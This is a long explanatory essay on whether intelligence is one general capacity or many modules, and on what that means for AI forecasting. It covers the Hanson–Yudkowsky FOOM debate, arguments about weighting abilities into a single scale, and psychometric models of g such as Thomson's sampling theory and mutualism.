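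A reader replied that the list mixes two kinds of limit. The limit in thermodynamics is constant, but in a field like finance a new theory changes the thing it describes, because traders who discover a pattern in prices trade on it until it disappears. Intelligence doesn't fit either kind very well. Chemical bonds don't change when a machine learns how they work, and no known law of physics makes each new skill very hard to acquire. Hanson's own reason, which is closer to the one from finance, is that competing software firms have already made the profitable improvements, so most of the remaining ones would cost more than they would earn. That is a good reason not to expect easy gains from known methods, but it is little evidence about methods that nobody has found yet.

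Of the five fields, ecosystems probably offer the best comparison, since evolution produced both forests and brains. But natural selection is a simple process, and it produced all the detail in forests without foresight. A simple learning process might produce many modules in a machine in the same way. Intelligence could then belong on Hanson's list and still be improved through one thing, the process that produces the modules. How quickly a machine could improve would depend on how much time, data and computing power that process needed.

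### A module that builds other modules

The most serious problem for the many-modules view is that one module might build the others. DragonGod suspects that people have such a module. An engineer who improved it would also improve everything it later builds, and it might build a better version of itself.

Hanson's 2014 post gives two replies. The first is that learning is itself a bundle of many specific kinds of learning, so a project would have to improve at hundreds of them to become much better at learning in general, which is very hard for a small team. The second, the point about sharing, is that if someone invents a good module-builder, other projects will soon have one too.

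Events so far have favored the second reply. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review that scores both men's predictions, finds that Yudkowsky expected AI designs to remain so different that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other technologies, which would make improvements easier to share. Developers did converge on neural networks, and largely on a single design, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can now help with speech, text and images.

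However, similar designs only make sharing possible, and a developer may still refuse. A company can also sell access to a model without revealing how it made the model, so it doesn't face the choice between secrecy and revenue that Hanson described.

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson restated what a local explosion would require. The project would have to stop others from using its key innovation while the explosion lasted. The system would need to be far smarter in most important areas, coordinate its enormous internal operations, and act as an agent with its own plans. Hanson accepted that this was logically possible but thought many people gave it far too high a probability.

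He soon responded, in *AI Risk Again*, to the suggestion that models trained to predict the next word could reach human performance with enough data and hardware. He wrote that even this wouldn't be enough for a rapid local explosion. The system would also have to be very good at designing and testing alternative architectures, and success still wouldn't be guaranteed.

Some people close to the field expect AI systems to have that skill soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it at least 60% likely that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*). Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating research is enough for superintelligence.

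The many-modules view offers one reason to agree with Reed. AI research is one group of tasks, and a system that excels at it may still lack the modules for treating patients or running a factory. But if the system is good at building the modules other fields need, it may soon acquire them. How soon depends largely on whether existing data contain the necessary information or the system must wait for experience in hospitals and factories.

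Drexler includes the module-builder in his account, as the service of developing new services. By 2019 he could point to programs that searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide what the programs should search through. He thinks automating more of the research could make progress very fast, but the improvement would take place across a network of research tools, and no single agent would have to rewrite itself. So someone can accept a module-builder, and even rapid improvement, and still doubt that one machine will get far ahead of the rest of the world.

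### Rearranging the parts

Hanson's argument also assumes that getting much smarter mostly means acquiring better modules. A reader of *I Still Don't Get Foom* objected that big changes often come from using existing things differently. The reader cited Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who reduced patient deaths by having his colleagues wash their hands, and Malcom McLean, who made the standard container, rather than the cargo inside it, the unit of shipping. Handwashing, ships and trucks all existed already. The reader thought that an AI able to question its own basic assumptions could likewise change the world in weeks, however few modules it had.

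The examples show that a rearrangement can bring large gains, but they are poor evidence that the gains come quickly. Many doctors resisted Semmelweis for years. Container shipping took more than a decade to spread because ports needed new cranes and the industry had to agree on box sizes. It also spread to McLean's competitors, as Hanson would expect. But an AI system that rearranged its own software wouldn't need new physical equipment like cranes, so the change inside the machine could be much faster than these examples suggest.

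Hanson counts finding new ways to combine modules as a kind of innovation, but he thinks rearranging them rarely achieves much. He softened this view a little in the Overcoming Bias post *Foom Update* (2022), where he granted that recent AI systems suggest "a substantial influence of architecture" on performance, though he didn't think the effect was obviously larger than in most earlier systems.

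### Learning methods that replaced hand-built parts

The many-modules view has done less well on the question of where modules come from. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson was hopeful about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a huge database by hand. He agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance of working. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might contain too little information or store it in the wrong form. The company behind Cyc now claims it has 25 million axioms, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that language models, which use none of them, are better at almost everything.

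In his criticism of Drexler's report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that, in general, a system that can learn a whole task from start to finish will work better than one that people have divided into parts. This pattern is related to what AI researchers call the bitter lesson. Another critic added that if many services need similar abilities, merging them will probably be more efficient.

Hanson quoted both in *How Lumpy AI Services?* but was unconvinced. He replied that beginners have always overestimated how easy it is to build large software systems without much internal structure. The best learning systems of 2019 already had a lot of structure, and he expected systems with a much wider range to need a lot more.

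Yudkowsky later claimed that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had proved Hanson wrong. GPT-3 was mostly one large transformer, and it could do many tasks without separate training for each. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* agrees that simple networks now do many things across domains, but finds no place in the debate where Yudkowsky clearly predicted this. It treats the question as too unclear to score for either man.

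The same review gives Hanson more credit on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Hanson thought that progress came mostly when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, is a famous example. Its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than before in about a week. The computing power used in training runs then grew rapidly for the rest of the decade.

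Human knowledge has mattered too, though the evidence is more mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. Broader systems such as GPT-4, however, learned from a large share of everything people have written.

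This history counts against step 3 and supports step 5 fairly well. Developers don't have to write thousands of modules, because one training procedure can improve a model's performance on thousands of tasks. This holds even if the trained network turns out to consist of separate modules. But the procedure has needed enormous amounts of hardware and data, which are hard to assemble in a basement. Hanson's argument is therefore still much stronger against a tiny project than against a company that already has a large share of the world's computers.

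### What the view predicts

If intelligence is many separate modules, progress should be gradual. Hanson thinks that a few insights apply widely but most apply narrowly, so a useful technology usually needs thousands of small improvements. No single invention, for example, turned aircraft from curiosities into an industry. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little improvements rather than a few big ones.

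Gradual progress can still be fast. Hanson expects the economy's move to much faster growth to take about a decade, with another speed-up possible a year or two later. But he also thought this move was a long way off. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that the AI boom of the time didn't seem different from earlier ones. People such as Clark now think his timeline was much too long. But the timeline came from Hanson's estimate of how many improvements were still needed and how fast people were making them, so someone can reject that estimate and still believe that intelligence is many separate modules.

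Hanson's one exception to gradual progress is brain emulation, which would copy a human brain into a computer in detail. He finds it plausible that this could bring a sudden gain, because an emulation would be of little use until it worked and would then have all of a person's modules at once.

Another prediction is that many firms will share in the progress, with the leaders only slightly ahead. Hanson saw weak support for this in 2022, when the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best. But we can't infer much from close competition about what is inside the systems, because the firms might be just as close if general intelligence had a single core and every firm knew how to train one.

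The view also predicts uneven abilities, because a system will be good at the tasks its modules serve and worse at others. Hanson thinks people are bad at most mental tasks that didn't matter to their ancestors. People have coined the term "jagged intelligence" for the unevenness of current AI systems. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes tests from 2025 in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In a problem about someone picking kiwis over three days, the added detail was that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. All the models tested did substantially worse with the extra details.

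The kiwi problem is weak evidence for separate modules. Both versions require the same arithmetic, so a missing arithmetic module can't explain the difference in the models' results. The models may have lacked a module for ignoring irrelevant details, or they may have had one general process that was easy to distract. A lasting gap between whole fields would be better evidence for modules, for example if models improved at mathematics for years without improving at law. If learning mathematics made models better at many other subjects, that would count against the view.

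## Whether a summary of many abilities can still be a useful scale

Someone who agrees with Hanson that a mind consists of thousands of modules can still rank minds by intelligence, just as a car buyer can rank engines by horsepower. The ranking will be informative if a mind that is good at some things tends to be good at the rest. If not, the ranking will depend on which abilities the ranker chose to count, and how heavily.

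### Intelligence as a word like "strength"

The blogger Scott Alexander defends such rankings in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He denies that predicting an intelligence explosion requires Platonism, the belief in a pure essence of intelligence apart from anything intelligent beings do. He says the prediction only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that other concepts do, as a bundle of useful correlations.

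His example is strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, that he has a firmer grip, and so on. Each of these claims covers many smaller ones, such as how the two would do on a particular grip test on a particular day. Nobody could list them all, but there is no need to, because if a few are true, the rest almost certainly are too.

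The word "strength" works less well for comparing Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger. Tyson might win a boxing match while Schwarzenegger lifts more, and Alexander thinks anyone who insists one of them is objectively stronger is asking too much of the concept. He says the concept would be worthless, and people should stop using it, if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win fights.

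By this test, Alexander thinks intelligence does about as well as strength. He cites a correlation of 0.72 between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. So it makes sense to say that Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no objective answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

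The strengths of different muscles are correlated because the muscles in one body share its age, health and hormones, and an athlete trains many of them at once, not because a single organ produces strength. Alexander lists similar shared causes for mental abilities, including schooling, nutrition, exposure to lead and, across species, the number of neurons. A scale can therefore be useful even if no single mechanism underlies it. Geary (2026), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, likewise suggests that the g factor, which captures what scores on different mental tests have in common, is "potentially just a summary variable", and that people may reach similar scores with different strengths and weaknesses.

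### What the bitter lesson supports

Alexander also argues from the history of AI. As he tells it, fashionable researchers of the 2000s and 2010s thought that believing in "intelligence" was like believing that a car is made of horsepower, and that an engineer who added enough of it could ignore the spark plugs. They expected progress to come from experts in language and vision working out the details. OpenAI instead trained a very large network on a very large amount of data, which Alexander calls the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy, and it worked.

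The computer scientist Richard Sutton had described the general pattern four years earlier in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually win by a large margin, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project the supply looks fixed, so researchers improve their system by building in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but the additions complicate the system and make it harder to benefit from more computing power. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method overtakes the system.

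Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game were dismayed.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
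- **Vision.** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple shapes. Modern networks build in only a few general assumptions and do much better.

These cases don't all support Alexander's conclusion. The chess program followed Sutton's lesson perfectly and could do nothing except play chess. The lesson is that one method can produce skilled systems in many fields, not that one system will be skilled in many fields. To support the claim about one system, Alexander also needs the observation that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 and GPT-2 on both parts of the SAT.

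Sutton's second lesson, which Hanson could accept, is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so developers should build only the methods that let machines discover those contents themselves. The success of large networks therefore vindicated the concept of intelligence in the modest sense that Alexander defends, because it became useful to say that one model was generally better than another, whatever was inside them.

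### The objection that no weighting is privileged

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale of intelligence could be more than an invention. They imagine someone building one by sorting mental tasks into types, weighting each type, testing a system on all of them and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for being very bad at something important. The system scores 3.56 on this scale, called Model X. But they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

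They see no neutral way to choose between the models. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, so leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human thought. But it isn't obvious that vision belongs on the same scale as verbal puzzles, or how to weigh accumulated knowledge against flexible reasoning. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help much either, because people do well only in a narrow range of environments and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Judging machines only by human tasks may be as unfair as judging people by how well they echolocate compared with dolphins.

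A small example shows how much of a ranking this objection threatens. Three systems take a mathematics test and a vision test, each marked out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Vision | Total with mathematics at 0.7, vision at 0.3 | Total with mathematics at 0.3, vision at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 72 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 42.5 | 32.5 |

If w is the weight on mathematics, and vision gets the rest, the totals are:

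- A: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w
- B: 60w + 60(1 − w) = 60
- C: 50w + 25(1 − w) = 25 + 25w

A scores higher than B when w is greater than 0.5 and lower when w is less than 0.5. Nothing about the systems determines which weight is correct, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about A and B. But C comes last whatever w is, because it is worse than A and B at both tasks. It trails A by at least 5 points and B by at least 10.

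The choice of tests and the method of combining scores also affect how A and B compare. With equal weights they tie at 60. If the examiner replaces the vision test with a harder one that halves everyone's vision score, A leads by 52.5 to 45, although neither system has changed. If the examiner keeps the original tests but takes the square root of the product of the two scores, which penalises uneven scores, B leads by 60 to about 52. C is still last in both cases.

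So the objection leaves what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others don't. The number of pairs with a definite ranking depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. Suppose that two evenly matched systems take ten tests and that doing well on one gives no information about the others. The chance that one of the systems wins all ten is 1 in 512, so almost every ranking would depend on how the tests are weighted. One system winning every test becomes much more common if the abilities are strongly correlated or one system is far ahead of the other. Both conditions hold in Alexander's comparison of Einstein with a toddler.

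Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with Alexander about how strong the correlations are. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have fairly specific abilities and no all-purpose one. They also point out that a correlation found in people needn't hold in machines. Both points are about evidence, and neither follows from the need to choose weights.

### Kelly's case against a ladder

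Even a very lopsided comparison between minds usually has exceptions. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) notes in *The AI Cargo Cult* that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. He uses this example against the idea that minds stand on a ladder, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and future machines above them. He also challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla. Biologists have many measures of animal thinking, but he knows of no single measure that would produce such a ranking.

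Kelly thinks the idea of a ladder of intelligence comes from a mistaken picture of evolution, in which fish advance to reptiles, then mammals, then humans. Every living species is the product of about three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

This conclusion is too strong, because many pairs of animals may be rankable even if all eight can't be put in a complete order. Exceptions like the acorns needn't matter much either. Suppose a person scores 90 on each of nine abilities and 20 on remembering acorns, while a squirrel scores 5 on each of the nine and 80 on remembering acorns. The squirrel gets the higher total only if remembering acorns receives more than about 59% of the weight.

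Chilson and Schwitzgebel could correctly reply that a person picked the nine abilities, and that a list made for squirrels might cover nine kinds of climbing and hoarding. But forecasters have a reason for their choice, because they want to know how AI will affect jobs, science and war, and those questions determine which tasks count. This is consistent with the philosophers' description of general intelligence as "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest".

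Kelly's forecast relies on the concept of being smarter than humans, which he calls meaningless. He predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that no single system will do everything better than people do. A system that did would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' parody of this kind of scepticism, appeared three weeks before Kelly's essay. It offers seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The parody also applies to Kelly's argument. Size has several dimensions too, since a flagpole is taller than an elephant but much lighter, yet nobody doubts that a cargo ship is bigger than a sailor. But the comparison doesn't prove that intelligence is as easy to compare as size. A cargo ship exceeds a sailor in height, length, weight and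 volume, and forecasters can't assume that a machine will likewise surpass humans in every mental ability.

On his blog, The Technium, Kelly has since compared intelligence to a chemical compound of dozens or perhaps hundreds of cognitive elements, most of them still unknown. He may well be right, but this is more an argument against intelligence being one basic thing than against measuring it on a scale. Chemists can rank compounds by density or boiling point, however many elements they contain.

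### What one strange mistake shows

If abilities in a machine don't go together as they do in people, the machine's mistakes will be hard to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Some critics conclude that such programs never learned the concepts behind the labels.

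Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer an explanation by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose experiments suggest that the alterations change real features of the image that the classifier consistently uses but people can't see. On this account, a program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but the mistake alone doesn't show that it is generally unintelligent. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence.

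The philosophers suspect that critics who make too much of such mistakes are assuming a single scale. But a scale alone doesn't justify the critics' conclusion. If a score is an average, a system with a high score can still fail badly at a few tasks, and Alexander expects such exceptions. The critics would also have to assume that a more intelligent system can do everything a less intelligent one can. That assumption is false, since squirrels are better than people at remembering where they buried acorns.

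The same caution applies to successes. Language models can do better than the average person on IQ tests, but the tests were designed for people. At best, a high score is correlated with other abilities in people, which doesn't guarantee that a machine has those abilities too. A single failure can still matter a great deal to someone about to rely on the system for that task, but it isn't good evidence of how the system does on other tasks.

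### LeCun and Hassabis

Two prominent AI researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing", because people are highly specialised and only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

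Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

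Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly Turing-complete, which they don't think is obvious, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people overlook the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

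A grid of nine squares, each black or white, can form 512 pictures, and there are 2^512, or about 10^154, ways to sort those pictures into two groups. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these groupings. But that fraction counts every grouping equally, as the No Free Lunch theorem does, and nearly all of them follow no pattern that anyone would want to learn.

The two men therefore disagree partly about how much weight to give different problems. LeCun counts all the problems that could exist, while Hassabis is impressed by the ones people have solved. Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak because, like Ruthenis's argument, it ignores how long the learning would take. His point about inventing chess and aircraft is better, because people invented both with the time and memory they actually had.

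Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to outperform people at anything they can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring how quickly a system learns new skills, so that researchers wouldn't have to test an endless list of existing ones.

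The weighting problem applies to this measure too. Suppose one system learns in a day to predict how proteins fold but needs a month to learn to fold laundry, while another needs a week for each. Which system adapts faster overall depends on how much weight each task gets. The paper says that tasks outside the human range must have utility, but leaves open how to define utility or judge a task's importance.

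Its other main claim is that specialized systems will outperform general ones. Training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, but it can hurt performance when they compete for the network's capacity. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on one problem. According to the paper, this is consistent with the bitter lesson. More computing power may mean that developers need to know less about proteins, but a system that works only on proteins will still have an advantage. Kelly similarly argues that no design can be the best at everything.

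This is a good reason to expect a specialist to beat a generalist with the same resources. But a general AI system could be second best in every field and still do better than human experts, just as a phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera from the same year but better ones than most people's digital cameras took in 2000. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that one system could match the specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. From the outside, it would look like a single general system.

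Hassabis and LeCun disagreed less about the technology than about the concept. Fortune (2026) reports that both said at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called the systems of the time "nowhere near" it. Their tone differed more later in the year. According to The Decoder, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes fast enough to transform human life, while LeCun suggested that current language models weren't intelligent at all. His reason was that a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training.

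### What a forecaster can say

On Alexander's view, a model with a much higher overall score will probably do better at most tasks of the kinds that have improved together, including untested ones. Predicting untested results is the main reason to have a scale. But a forecaster can't be nearly as confident about any one task.

That limit also applies to the intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten illustrates such an explosion with a box of steroids that has a very tight lid. Someone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger still, so a "strength explosion" makes sense even though strength is only a bundle of abilities. Similarly, an AI system better than people at designing chips could help make larger AI systems. Alexander says this shows only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. Opening a tight lid requires a strong grip, which someone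 with powerful legs might lack. A forecast of an explosion likewise depends on whether AI becomes good at chip design in particular, and a rising overall score is only indirect evidence of that.

On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, a forecaster can still say that one system is better than another at every task that matters for some purpose, or combine scores with weights chosen for that purpose, such as how much employers pay people to do each task. The view rules out an unqualified claim that AI is at 80% of human intelligence, and it gives no reason to expect machines to resemble people before they surpass them. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard, because a system could be far ahead in many fields while still making counting mistakes.

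Dates for "human-level AI" have the same problem. Suppose people score 60 in both mathematics and vision. An AI system scores 40 in mathematics and gains 10 points a year, and it scores 20 in vision and gains 5 a year. It will match people in mathematics after two years and in vision after eight. If mathematics has a weight of 0.7 and vision 0.3, the system's weighted total will match theirs after about three years. If the weights are swapped, that will take about five years. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how the system will progress could defend any date from two years to eight by choosing different weights, and so has to state the weights along with the date.

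## What correlated scores show about people and AI models

The choice of weights matters less when abilities rise and fall together. For more than a century, psychologists have measured how closely people's abilities correlate, and researchers now apply the same statistics to AI models. Scores on different tests are strongly correlated in both people and models.

### Spearman's g factor

Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, proposed that a single general intelligence, or g, lies behind scores on very different mental tests. He had found that English schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, the positive manifold. It is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology, according to *Do Executive Attentional Processes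 Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*.

To extract g, a psychologist gives a set of tests to many people and rescales the results so that every test has the same average and the same spread. The psychologist then looks for the weighted total of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variance, a standard measure of how much people's scores differ. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. If there are k tests and every pair correlates at r, its share of the variance is

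share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.40 give a share of 46% of the variance. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in real tests, so 46% is typical. But the share also depends on the number of tests, and two tests that correlate at 0.40 would give 70%.

Factor analysis, the method Spearman pioneered, differs slightly in treating each score as a part due to g plus a part specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is its loading, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so 0.40 for loadings of 0.8 and 0.5. The analyst chooses the loadings that come closest to reproducing all the observed correlations. One factor is rarely quite enough, because some tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings.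 Psychologists therefore usually place some broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, between g and the individual tests.

g does not depend much on which tests a psychologist happens to use. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which separately constructed sets of tests gave g factors that correlated at more than 0.95. g also predicts people's education, job performance and health. All this makes it a good summary. Krakauer distinguishes the summary, which he calls psychometric g, from psychological g, a single capacity inside a person that would explain why the scores correlate.

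Statistics alone can't show whether correlated scores have a common cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate this with a set of mediocre thermometers. If they are all read in many different places, factor analysis will find one factor, temperature, which does cause the readings. An economic index could be calculated the same way, but it only summarises correlated figures and doesn't cause any of them.

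### Thomson's alternative

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that positive correlations don't require a general factor. He supposed that the mind has many elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. The basic arithmetic is simple, but *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* reports that the theory received little attention at the time because people found it hard to understand.

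Suppose everyone has the same 1,000 modules, but how well each one works varies from person to person and is unrelated to how well the others work. A person's test score is the total quality of the modules the test uses. Tests A and B each use 400 modules, chosen separately at random. Each of A's modules has a 40% chance of being among B's, so the tests share about 160.

If every module contributes one unit of variance, each test has a variance of 400, because independent contributions simply add up. Only the shared modules make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance, which measures this, is about 160. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which is √400 × √400, or 400:

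correlation = 160 ÷ 400 = 0.40

Some pairs of tests will overlap more than others by chance, but nearly all pairs will share between 145 and 175 modules. A psychologist who gave people ten such tests would find correlations of about 0.40 between every pair, and a first component that accounts for about 46% of the variance. The result would look very much like g, even though the modules are unrelated to one another.

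The resemblance also holds for tests of different breadth. If one test uses a fraction p of all the modules and another uses a fraction q, they correlate on average at √p × √q, which has the same form as the product of two loadings. Tests that use 640 and 250 of 1,000 modules share about 160 and correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, as would two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a real g. A table of correlations that fits one theory will therefore fit the other about equally well.

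Robin Hanson mentions the same possibility in passing in his 2014 Overcoming Bias post on local explosions, saying that a g factor would appear "even with independent module variation".

He is right, but Thomson's arithmetic also restricts what the modules can be like. If each test used only 10 modules out of 1,000, the correlation between tests would be 0.01. To get the correlation of 0.72 that Scott Alexander cites for the two halves of the SAT, each half must use about 720 modules, and the halves must share about 518. A mind like that has no single core, but more than half of its modules help with both algebra and reading, so they aren't narrowly specialized. The halves could share fewer modules if a few widely used ones varied much more from person to person than the rest, but those few would then look rather like a core.

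### Abilities that help one another grow

Thomson's modules stay independent. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the mutualism model, in which abilities start out independent but become correlated because they help one another develop. For instance, a larger vocabulary helps a child follow more complicated reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of new words.

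The researchers borrowed their equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

- xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the speed of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help from the others. It depends on the person's genes and environment.
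- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i.

Each ability stops growing at xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, which is its own limit, Kᵢ, plus what the other abilities add.

If a child's limits are 10 for vocabulary and 5 for reasoning, and M is 0.2 in both directions, vocabulary ends up at about 11.5 and reasoning at about 7.3. If the two limits are equally variable but uncorrelated across many children, their final abilities will still correlate at 2M ÷ (1 + M²), or about 0.38.

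If all abilities help each other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor on which all tests load equally. The model also works with weak links between only some of the abilities, so it is compatible with the fact that practising one skill usually improves only closely related ones. Van der Maas and colleagues say mutualism can also explain why tests in early childhood are poor predictors of later intelligence, and why genes account for more of the differences in g as people get older.

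Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It distinguishes general executive processes, such as those that control attention, from processes that serve a particular domain, such as language. Suppose a mind has 100 executive processes and 900 specialised ones, and each test uses 80 executive and 100 specialised processes. Two unrelated tests will share about 64 executive processes and 11 specialised ones, and will correlate at 75 ÷ 180, or 0.42. If each test drew its 180 processes at random from all 1,000, the correlation would be only 0.18. So most of g could come from a fairly small part of the mind, if most tests use that part. The theory lies between the single-core and many-modules views, because the processes behind g are general but there are many of them.

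### Replies from defenders of a causal g

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who believed that g was a real cause, objected to sampling theories like Thomson's for several reasons. Some narrow tests have high g loadings, but in Thomson's model only tests that use a large fraction of the modules should. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. And if every task relies on hundreds of widely shared modules, brain damage should impair nearly everything a little, but it sometimes destroys one specific ability.

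Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust. They add that Kovacs and Conway's theory can predict some specific patterns of correlation. A defender of sampling can also reply that a test with simple instructions may still use many processes, but this reply needs an independent count of those processes. Otherwise, any high loading could be taken as proof that a test uses many.

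The evidence from brain damage is a good objection to the idea that tests sample modules purely at random. But it does little to support a single general cause, because an injury that destroys one ability and spares the rest shows that some mechanisms serve only some tasks. Process overlap theory explains such cases better because it includes specialised processes.

Gilles Gignac argued against mutualism that g is already stable from the age of three. If abilities become correlated by strengthening one another, he reasoned, the correlations should be weaker in young children and grow with age. He also thought it very unlikely that the links between abilities would happen to form a pattern that one factor could describe. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. Richard Nisbett and others criticized the model for not separating the effects of genes and environment. The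 equation for Kᵢ includes both, but van der Maas and colleagues accept the criticism in part. They are defending their own theory, but allow that a common cause, overlapping processes and mutual strengthening could all contribute to g.

The biggest difficulty for a causal g is that psychologists still don't agree on what it is. Spearman suggested mental energy. Others have proposed mental processing speed, working memory, efficient neurons or a particular brain network. Each is possible, but "g causes the correlations" explains very little until someone can say which is correct.

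Test scores also have a more basic limitation as evidence for a core, because their correlations come entirely from differences between people. A core that worked equally well in everyone could be essential to every task and still contribute nothing to g, just as having wheels is essential to every car but doesn't explain why some cars are faster. The strength of the g factor therefore can't prove or disprove that a core exists.

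### Factor analyses of AI models

To run the same analysis on AI, researchers treat models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. The early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) analysed results for only 29 models on HELM, a collection of language tests, and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors weren't independent, since comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

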